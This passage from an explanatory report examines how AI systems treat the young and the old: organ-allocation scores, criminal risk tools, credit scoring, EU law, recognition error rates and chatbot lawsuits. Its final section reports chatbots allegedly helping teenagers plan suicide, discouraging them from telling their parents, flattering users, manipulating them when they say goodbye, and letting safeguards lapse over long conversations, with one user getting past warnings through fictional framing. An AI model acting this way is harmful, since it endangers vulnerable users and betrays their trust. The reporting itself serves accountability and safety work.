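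Waiting also causes harm that the score does not count. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, includes an account from someone who waited over three years, was too ill to work by the second, and received a transplant at 39. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, so the scheme did not create the whole gap.

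The score has a five-year limit because its developers lacked good records beyond five years after a transplant. They had even less data on people who go without one. Few patients remain on the waiting list after two years, so NHS Blood and Transplant used a simulated survival curve when it updated the score. The median prediction for younger patients is 861 days, which is past the two-year point where real data become scarce.

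Measuring survival over a longer period may not favour the youngest patients as much as it does in the invented example. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had transplants with people who didn't. The gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. These figures also count survival only up to a limit, although a longer one, so they leave out the decades that a successful transplant can give a 25-year-old. They suggest that patients in their thirties and forties gain about as much as those in their fifties and sixties, which is hard to reconcile with a score that gives the older group nearly twice as much.

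### What the health service replied and changed

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme on the grounds that it reduced deaths. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved lives, but suspect that part of the improvement came from replacing regional lists with a national one.

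The later record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the period to September 2025. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted part of that period, so the worst results may not be due to the score.

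A patient group had warned officials about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme started. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly because patients with liver cancer were getting few offers, but kept the limit. It then began a formal review. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, responded to the draft in *NLOS*. Its response shows that the reviewers recommended a score based on need, including quality of life, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable.

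Removing age would probably narrow the gap in scores, because the younger and older patients in Edinburgh were about equally ill. But the score would still leave out a young patient's later decades. Narayanan and colleagues prefer better data, or a deliberate adjustment so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the reviewers had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the changes. Rowe had co-written published criticism of the score. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page for the *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the benefit score as the basis for matching livers to patients.

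The same organisation has chosen to use age more openly in allocating hearts. On 2 December 2026, it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). A fair-innings argument supports this use of age, as does the simpler aim of ending an existing disadvantage.

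### Youth in criminal risk scores

Many American courts use software or points-based forms to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The estimates can influence bail, sentences, probation and parole. One of the best-known tools is COMPAS, which rates defendants from 1 to 10. Its practitioner's guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

risk = − (a × age) − (b × age at first arrest) + (c × history of violence) + (d × education and work problems) + (e × history of breaking court conditions)

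The letters stand for weights, which the company behind COMPAS keeps secret. The minus signs mean that defendants get higher scores if they are younger or were first arrested at a younger age.

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, estimated that age explains roughly 60 per cent of the variation in this risk score among defendants. This doesn't mean that 60 per cent of each person's score comes from age, and the share would be smaller among defendants of similar ages.

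Stevenson and Slobogin found that other common tools show similar patterns to COMPAS. To predict new crime, the Public Safety Assessment, which judges use before trial, adds two points for being 22 or younger, the same number it adds for three or more violent convictions.

These weights probably improve the predictions, because offending tends to peak in the late teens or early twenties and then decline. But courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. The US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), partly because adolescents are less mature and more open to pressure. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales list age and lack of maturity as possible reasons to reduce a sentence.

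Blame and risk are different questions, so a judge can consistently believe that a 19-year-old is less culpable than a 40-year-old and more likely to reoffend. But a judge who sees only a risk score of "8 out of 10" may not realise how much of it comes from being 19. The judge might then reduce the sentence for youth and increase it for high risk, without noticing that youth caused both adjustments. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that courts should be told how heavily a score depends on age, which would at least make the conflict visible.

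Daniels's argument gives these scores little support. Everyone is 19 once, but the higher score harms only people arrested at that age. A prison term at 19 can also damage decades of work and family life, and a lower score at 50 won't compensate for it.

Age at first arrest has the additional problem that it never changes. A 50-year-old who was first arrested at 16 will have the higher score for life. So the usual excuse for treating age differently from race, that people don't stay the same age, doesn't apply.

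How long a decision's effects last also matters. Being 19 may be relevant to whether someone will offend in the three months before a trial, but it is a poor reason for a ten-year sentence, because the person would serve most of it after the riskiest years had passed.

### The Finnish credit decision

In 2015 a credit company refused to finance a Finnish man's online purchase of building materials. He had no record of missed payments. The company had scored him by his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, using statistics on how often people in each group had payment problems. It had not examined his own income or finances.

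Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled in March 2018 that the practice was unlawful discrimination on several grounds. The company would have granted the credit if the applicant had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable if the company didn't comply.

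The company argued that it was assessing credit risk, as lenders must. The tribunal accepted that aim but held that the law required the company to assess the applicant himself, and that other people's payment records couldn't substitute for that assessment. The ruling is strong evidence that the system used age directly, because it is a formal decision about an actual scoring system. It is weaker evidence about how much age affected this applicant, because the changes that would have reversed the refusal were to his sex and language.

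Of the four factors, age is the easiest to defend on the grounds that disadvantages even out over a lifetime. A borrower whose age counts against them at 25 may benefit from it at 45, while a native Finnish speaker will never become a native Swedish speaker. But the tribunal's main objection still applies to age. If the lender looks only at group averages, a careful 25-year-old has no way to show that the average for 25-year-olds is misleading in their case.

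Other countries set different limits. British equality law lets financial firms use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. US law lets lenders include age in a statistically sound credit score, but they may not count it against anyone aged 62 or over. Younger borrowers don't get this protection, perhaps because they have more time to recover from a refusal.

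### When EU law allows age differences

The EU's main rule on age is the Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which covers work and training. An employer can normally justify direct discrimination by race or sex only in narrow circumstances, such as a genuine requirement of the job. Article 6 gives age a wider exception. A difference in treatment is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- It serves a legitimate aim, such as employment policy or training.
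- The means are appropriate, so they actually help to achieve that aim.
- The means are necessary, so a less harmful measure would not do as well.

The Court of Justice has said that the aims under Article 6 are social policy aims, so an employer's wish to cut costs or become more competitive isn't enough by itself. A European employer that used a birth-date rule like the one alleged against iTutorGroup would therefore struggle to meet the first condition, however accurate its software was.

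The court's rulings have depended on the details of each law. In *Mangold* (2005), it rejected a German law that let employers keep workers aged 52 and over on repeated fixed-term contracts. Germany had a legitimate aim, to help older unemployed people find work, but the law applied to everyone in that age group whatever their circumstances. In *Palacios de la Villa* (2007), the court accepted compulsory retirement at 65 for workers entitled to a pension, as a way to open jobs to others. Daniels's argument fits that case fairly well, since a worker who has to leave at 65 may have found a first job because somebody else had to leave.

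The directive doesn't cover credit or health care. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection against age discrimination to goods and services, but the member states must agree unanimously, and they had not done so by 2025. Until they agree, protection in these areas depends on national law. The Finnish borrower won because Finland's legislation goes further than the directive, and a borrower elsewhere in the EU might have had no claim of age discrimination.

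### The AI Act's ban on exploiting age

The EU AI Act deals with a different wrong. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. In a case about age, a regulator would have to establish four things:

1. Someone placed the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
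2. The system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age.
3. Its objective or effect is to distort their behaviour materially.
4. The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to them or to somebody else.

The word "effect" means a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

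The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They treat both children and older people as potentially vulnerable because of age. Their examples include a toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges for rewards and a system that targets older people with deceptive offers. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the ban means.

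Using age as an input is not enough to trigger the ban. The guidelines give lending systems that lawfully use a customer's age as an example of what can fall outside it. The ban wouldn't cover the liver score either, even if the UK were still in the EU, because the score ranks patients and isn't meant to change what they do. The Finnish lender's system would fit better under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI, which cover credit scoring and set requirements for things like data quality and human oversight.

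It is harder to tell whether the rule covers systems designed without regard to age. The rule doesn't require intent, so a company that never thought about children can still break it, but only if its system exploits their age in some way. Alexa's suggestion about the penny was dangerous partly because a child might follow it, yet a single bad answer to a request for a challenge doesn't clearly exploit the child's age. A voice assistant that learned that children respond to dares, and kept proposing riskier ones to hold their attention, would be much closer to the toy the Commission describes.

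## Do recognition systems fail more often on the young and the old?

Software that recognises faces, transcribes speech, detects pedestrians or reads medical scans tends to make more mistakes with children than with adults. The evidence about older people is strong for face recognition and thin for the other three. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on stored photographs, recordings and scans. These tests measure how often a system makes mistakes, but not how often those mistakes hurt people.

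### How unequal error arises

A model learns from examples, and some age groups appear in few of them. When researchers labelled the people in four standard collections of street photographs, only 591 of 20,115 were children.

More examples may not solve the whole problem, because children's bodies and voices can also make recognition harder. A small child takes up fewer pixels in a photograph, a baby's face changes shape within months, and a four-year-old may pronounce the same word in several ways.

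Using the same cut-off for all ages can widen the gap in error rates between age groups. Most recognition systems calculate a score and act if it passes a cut-off, which the developer usually chooses to suit the whole population. If one age group's scores run higher or lower than average, that cut-off produces more errors for that group.

### Face recognition

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person. A *false match* occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a *false non-match* when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

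The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the main independent tester of face recognition systems. In a 2019 study using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, it found higher false match rates among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, although results varied a lot between algorithms.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, shows that the pattern persists in an algorithm the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. The table converts some of the false match rates charted in the talk from logarithms to ordinary rates. The algorithm's threshold gives a nominal rate of 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Each comparison pairs two different women from the same country and age group.

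| Country of birth | Aged 12 to 20 | Aged 20 to 35 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Kenya | 1 in 210 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 100 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 830 | 1 in 850 | 1 in 72 |

The algorithm confused women over 65 with each other about 6 to 12 times as often as it did women aged 20 to 35. The youngest group had a clear disadvantage in Kenya, a small one in Poland and almost none in Nigeria. Country of birth mattered at least as much as age, since two Kenyan women of 30 were more likely to be falsely matched than two Polish women of 70.

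Better cameras would not remove this gap. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches happen even with excellent photographs. The main cause is that the faces are anatomically similar, though having too few training images of a group can also contribute. False non-matches depend much more on picture quality.

A false match does most damage when software searches a list of suspects. Grother gives the example of a casino that compares every visitor with 500 known cheats, using an algorithm with a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance (500 × 1/1,000,000) of triggering a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five. A group with ten times the false match rate would trigger ten times as many false alarms per visitor, but only if the list contained similar people. The Innovatrics algorithm confused Nigerian women over 65 with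 Nigerian women aged 20 to 35 only about once in 7,000 or 8,000 comparisons. An older woman would therefore be much less likely to be falsely matched to someone on a list of young shoplifters than the table might suggest.

NIST's chart starts at age 12, so it leaves out the children whose faces are hardest to tell apart. Apple warns that its Face ID phone lock is more likely to accept the wrong person among children under 13, because their distinct facial features may not have fully developed.

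Recognition systems also miss matches because children's faces change as they grow. Grother reports results for a Clearview AI algorithm that searched for people in a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. When the stored photograph showed someone in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60.

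Singh and Schuckers, in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, followed children for up to eight years and tested MagFace, an openly available model. It recognised 98.5 per cent of them after two years, 95.7 per cent after four, 87.2 per cent after six and 71.3 per cent after eight. Babies are even harder to recognise. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) found that four models were highly unreliable for babies under six months and much better by the age of two and a half to three.

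No one is at fault for some of these misses, because a photograph of a ten-year-old is a poor record of the same person at 18. An airport can deal with that by taking new photographs more often, but police looking for a child who disappeared eight years ago have to use an old one.

Neither kind of test records what happened to anyone afterwards. Grother discusses the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, but neither man was a child or an older person.

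### Speech recognition

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a child says "I want to read the dinosaur book" and the software writes "I want to eat the dinner book". Two of the seven words are wrong, an error rate of 29 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent, because software can add words that nobody said.

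The gap in speech recognition performance between adults and children varies widely from one set of recordings to another. The review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites results showing this for systems that use Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

| Recordings | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| A private collection | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| A collection with children aged 3 to 5 | 12% | 18% |
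| American homes, from head-mounted cameras | 30–37% | 21–111% |

In the American homes, error rates were higher for the younger children. Whisper also transcribed the adults' speech there poorly, so distance from the microphone and background noise probably explain part of the error.

The gap can be larger in other languages. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the medium-sized version of Whisper had an error rate of 119 per cent on Arabic-speaking children, compared with 60 and 20 per cent on two collections of mostly adult speech. The best version tested had an error rate of 66 per cent on the children. The adults were in different recordings, so age can't account for the whole difference.

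Even among children, other factors can affect accuracy more than age does. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) confirmed that Whisper transcribes children much less accurately than adults. But in recordings of autism assessments, its errors depended more on how severe a child's autism was than on whether the child was over eight.

Recent figures for older speakers are scarce. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Feng and colleagues, 2021), a study of Dutch, found that a recogniser transcribed teenagers' speech more accurately than that of children or people over 65. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) found that Whisper added whole phrases that nobody had said when transcribing about 1 per cent of recordings, and did so more often when the speaker paused for long periods. Such pauses are common in people with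 aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Older people are probably more exposed to this fault because strokes become more likely with age, but the study did not compare age groups.

Speech recognition errors do more harm when software is assessing the speaker than when it is taking a request for a song. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) reports that Whisper had an error rate of about 9.4 per cent on children reading aloud. If a child misreads 5 words in 100 and the software transcribes 9 incorrectly, a reading tutor that relies on the transcript will mark many correctly read words as mistakes.

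### Pedestrian detection

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from Peking University, King's College London and elsewhere, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. The researchers labelled each pedestrian by eye as a child or an adult. They kept only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these were fairly easy cases.

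On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. The paper describes the miss rate for children as "20.14% higher", but that figure is in percentage points, and a child was about 85 per cent more likely than an adult to go undetected. All eight detectors did worse on children, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The gaps between men and women, and between lighter- and darker-skinned people, were about one percentage point or less.

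Better detectors did not necessarily have a smaller gap between their miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1 per cent of children, about five times the rate for adults (5.2 per cent). At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2 per cent for children and 37.7 per cent for adults, although the night-time images included only about 70 children.

Li and colleagues think size is the likely cause. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in a photograph as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres, and small objects are hard to detect. The team could test this by comparing children with adults who appear the same height in the images. If the gap disappeared, sharper cameras would probably help more than additional photographs of children.

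The detectors in the study were research models that examined one image at a time. A driverless car takes many images a second and may also use radar and laser sensors, so these figures do not mean that driverless cars fail to detect 44 per cent of children. The study also put everyone who wasn't a child into one group, so it can't show whether detectors miss older people who stoop or use a walking frame.

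The newer *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture and partly hidden bodies instead of age, so it doesn't update the comparison between children and adults. It found that hiding the legs harmed detection more than hiding the head or upper body, which could matter for anyone who steps out from between parked cars.

### Driverless cars, children and school buses

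On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

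If Waymo's account is right, the child was injured even though the car recognised them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at that hour. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle that question if the human driver in it was also going 17 miles per hour. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the double-parked cars, before any child appeared.

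The larger investigation concerns school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began looking into Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Waymo told the regulator it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November, and it filed a formal recall in December.

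On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. The fix therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. The total number of incidents is not public, and the period after the fix was much longer than the part of the school year before it.

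Schools in Austin recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars and those in Atlanta reported 6, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a ticket. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

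The fault in these incidents lay in how Waymo's cars responded to school buses, and the incidents are not evidence that the cars detect children less reliably than adults. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported that in one January 2026 case in Austin, the car's software prompted a remote worker to check whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no. The risk still falls mainly on children, because they are the people the rule protects.

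### Medical AI

Most medical AI on the US market comes with no public evidence that anyone tested it on children. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 876 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by March 2024. The labels of 149 allowed use in children. According to their approval documents, 28 of those had been through tests that included children, and 22 had been tested only on adults. The documents for the other 99 did not make clear whether the tests included children. The FDA does not require manufacturers to disclose this, so some of the 99 may have been tested on children.

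*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later and stricter count, found that only 42 of 952 devices gave a specific age range under 18, while another 102 had general labels such as "all ages". The labels of 565 didn't mention age, so a hospital that buys one of those devices has to find out for itself whether it works on young children.

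Software designed for adults often works less well on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied such software to children's scans without adapting it. All but two reported worse performance, and the results were usually worst for children under two.

The steepest falls were in finding lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In one study, a deep-learning system found 95.5 per cent of nodules in adults but only 53.1 per cent in children. An older system, with features designed by hand, found fewer in adults (83.9 per cent) but more in children (68.4 per cent). The children's nodules were about half as wide on average, which probably explains much of the decline. Small size may also explain much of the decline for child pedestrians.

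An average for all children can also hide which children are most at risk. The vendor of a commercial chest X-ray product reported 97 to 99 per cent accuracy in adults, but researchers found that it was 87.5 per cent accurate in children. Children aged two or under accounted for 81.5 per cent of the errors. When the researchers excluded that age group and stopped counting enlarged hearts, accuracy rose to 96.9 per cent.

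These studies compared software with expert readings of old scans, so they did not document injuries. The closest thing to a report of harm is a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology that AI tools for sorting urgent scans, trained on adults, could give important findings in children too low a priority and delay their treatment.

This problem probably affects older patients less, because they make up a large share of the adults who have scans, but that doesn't rule out gaps for them.

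### Where better data has narrowed the gap

The clearest improvement is in software that outlines organs on scans, which doctors use to plan radiotherapy. Researchers compare the software's outline with an expert's using the Dice score:

Dice score = 2 × area inside both outlines ÷ (area of first outline + area of second outline)

In a 2024 study in Laborie and colleagues' review, a model that outlines organs was trained only on adults and scored on a scale from 0 (the outlines don't overlap) to 1 (they are identical). It scored 0.80 to 0.92 on adults, depending on the organ, but 0.07 to 0.65 on children up to age two. A version trained on both adults and children scored at least 0.79 for every organ and age group, and did as well on adults as the adult-only model.

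Small amounts of training data can also improve speech recognition. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) describes a recogniser that missed 17.7 per cent of the individual sounds children made. Further training on 165 minutes of children's speech cut this to 8.6 per cent.

A hospital usually can't retrain a product it has bought, but it may be able to change the threshold at which the product flags a problem. The chest X-ray software normally flagged a collapsed lung at a score of 15 per cent, but researchers found that 11 per cent worked better for children. In those aged two or under, the lower threshold raised the share of collapsed lungs the software caught from 50 to 60 per cent.

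## How have chatbots harmed children and older people?

Several families allege that a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide or helped a child plan one. In the best-known case involving an older person, a 76-year-old man died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a woman. Most of these harms built up over weeks or months of conversation, unlike errors in face or speech recognition, which happen in an instant. Records of the conversations often survive, so the parties argue more about what the chatbot caused than about what it wrote.

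### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on it, including one from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company had not properly tried to stop a child from forming a relationship like his with a character, that the relationship caused her son to withdraw from his family, and that the app responded inadequately when he mentioned self-harm. Court documents show that he was messaging a character moments before he died, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

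Garcia also sued Google. Character.AI's two founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which rehired them in 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed songs, films and video games for a death, and Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected chatbot output in the same way. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or the ideas it conveys, according to court papers in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage, so the company could have raised the point again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen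 Who Died by Suicide* (2025) overstates her decision by describing her as rejecting the free-speech argument.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not admit liability, and the terms were not public. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

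### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that he began confiding in ChatGPT within months, that it gave him information about suicide methods, and that it discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used.

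Adam's parents found the chat logs on his phone, so there is little doubt that the conversations took place, but their meaning is disputed. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, according to a count by the family's lawyers reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. That count doesn't separate encouragement from warnings. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. Both figures can be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one conversation and discourage a boy from talking to his mother in another.

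OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, looked for information elsewhere, got round its warnings by saying he was writing about a fictional character, and broke terms of use that prohibit discussing self-harm. His history matters because the family has to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. The argument about terms of use is weaker, because OpenAI could not reasonably expect a contract clause to stop users from discussing suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

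The Raines' case is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 other ChatGPT cases, despite the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation behind the suits.

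### Emma v. Google

The third case concerns a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the court papers, who found Google's Gemini on her school laptop. It involves no death and no companion app. EdTech Law Center, the firm representing her, gives the family's account in *Emma v. Google* (2026). Emma was not looking for a chatbot when Gemini appeared in her Google search results in its conversational form, AI Mode. She began using it heavily in December 2025, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night.

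Her parents allege that Gemini convinced her she had several severe mental disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. They say she had no history of mental illness. They also allege that Google's leaders knew the model released that December was dangerous. They cite KORA, a nonprofit project that gave the model failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health. Poor test results would show that the danger could have been discovered, but not that Google's leaders knew about it.

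Gemini alerted nobody, but separate monitoring software at the school flagged a document about the funeral. The software had the wrong settings and sent its alerts to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The counsellor contacted the family. Emma's mother logged in to the school account and saw her daughter writing a suicide note, and Emma's father reached her in time.

The family sued in November 2026, and Google has since moved the case from a California court to a federal one, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters. Google said it was reviewing the allegations and had worked with medical professionals on ways to direct young users to urgent help. The same week, it announced that Gemini would be off by default in school students' accounts, though administrators can turn it back on. Schools that keep Google Search must still accept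 its AI-written summaries.

Only the family's account is public so far. The timing fits their claim, since Emma's decline began when she started using the chatbot heavily, but distress can also lead someone to use a chatbot more. Her school records and the full transcripts could help distinguish between these explanations. The parents say Google lets ordinary account holders download complete conversations but withholds them from schools and families when the account belongs to a student.

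### How a long conversation goes wrong

When they asked the court to group the ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs blamed a combination of design features: memory for intimate details, a human-like manner, a tendency to affirm the user's emotions, constant attempts to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour. Their filing is a partisan document, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes, but the mechanism it describes is plausible, and researchers and companies have confirmed parts of it.

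1. **The persona invites attachment.** A character with a name and a backstory, or an assistant that remembers a quarrel from last week, is easy to treat as a friend. Some apps also resist being left. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, and found emotionally manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, in 37 per cent of cases.
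2. **Agreement accumulates.** Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. If a teenager writes that nobody at home understands her, the agreeable answer is that she is right. Her next message starts from there.
3. **Safeguards weaken.** OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at the first mention of suicide, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of warm and compliant replies make another one more likely. Another is that developers have mostly trained and tested safe behaviour on short exchanges.
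4. **Nobody takes over.** A school counsellor who heard what these teenagers wrote would call a parent or an ambulance. A chatbot typically shows a phone number and then carries on talking.

The fourth step may have mattered most for Adam Raine. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the company never intervened. If they are right, the software detected the danger but had no way to alert a person who could act. The alert at Emma's school also failed to reach someone who could act, because it went to a person who no longer worked there.

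These steps can happen with a user of any age. By the end of 2025 there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, involving six adults and four minors, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). The request to group the ChatGPT cases covered people who had died at 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. These numbers can't show which age group is at greater risk, because nobody has counted the users of each age who had similar conversations. There are still reasons to think age contributes. A 14-year-old has less experience of other relationships to compare with the one with the chatbot, can't easily arrange treatment alone, and depends on parents who may not know about the conversation.

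### Why checking each reply is not enough

Many chatbots use a filter that scores each message for risk and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.8. The filter might pass a reply that sympathises about a strict father (0.05), one that promises always to be there (0.1), and one that suggests waiting before telling a parent (0.3). Waiting could be good advice after a bad school report. But several hundred replies like these, sent to a child who has mentioned wanting to die, could cut the child off from everyone who might help.

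Jiao and colleagues use Setzer's death to argue that a relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a threshold. They therefore recommend judging entire sessions, giving guardians some visibility, and requiring escalation in a crisis.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, even if those signs came in another conversation. A separate model now writes short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT consults later. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent when the signs were spread across several conversations.

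OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, but the first figure implies an upper limit. If safe responses rose by half, the earlier version gave them in at most two thirds of the tests, because a higher rate would have risen above 100 per cent. If the company meant 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most one half. The tests were deliberately hard, so ordinary conversations would have gone better, but the results still suggest that ChatGPT often missed this kind of danger a year after Adam Raine's death.

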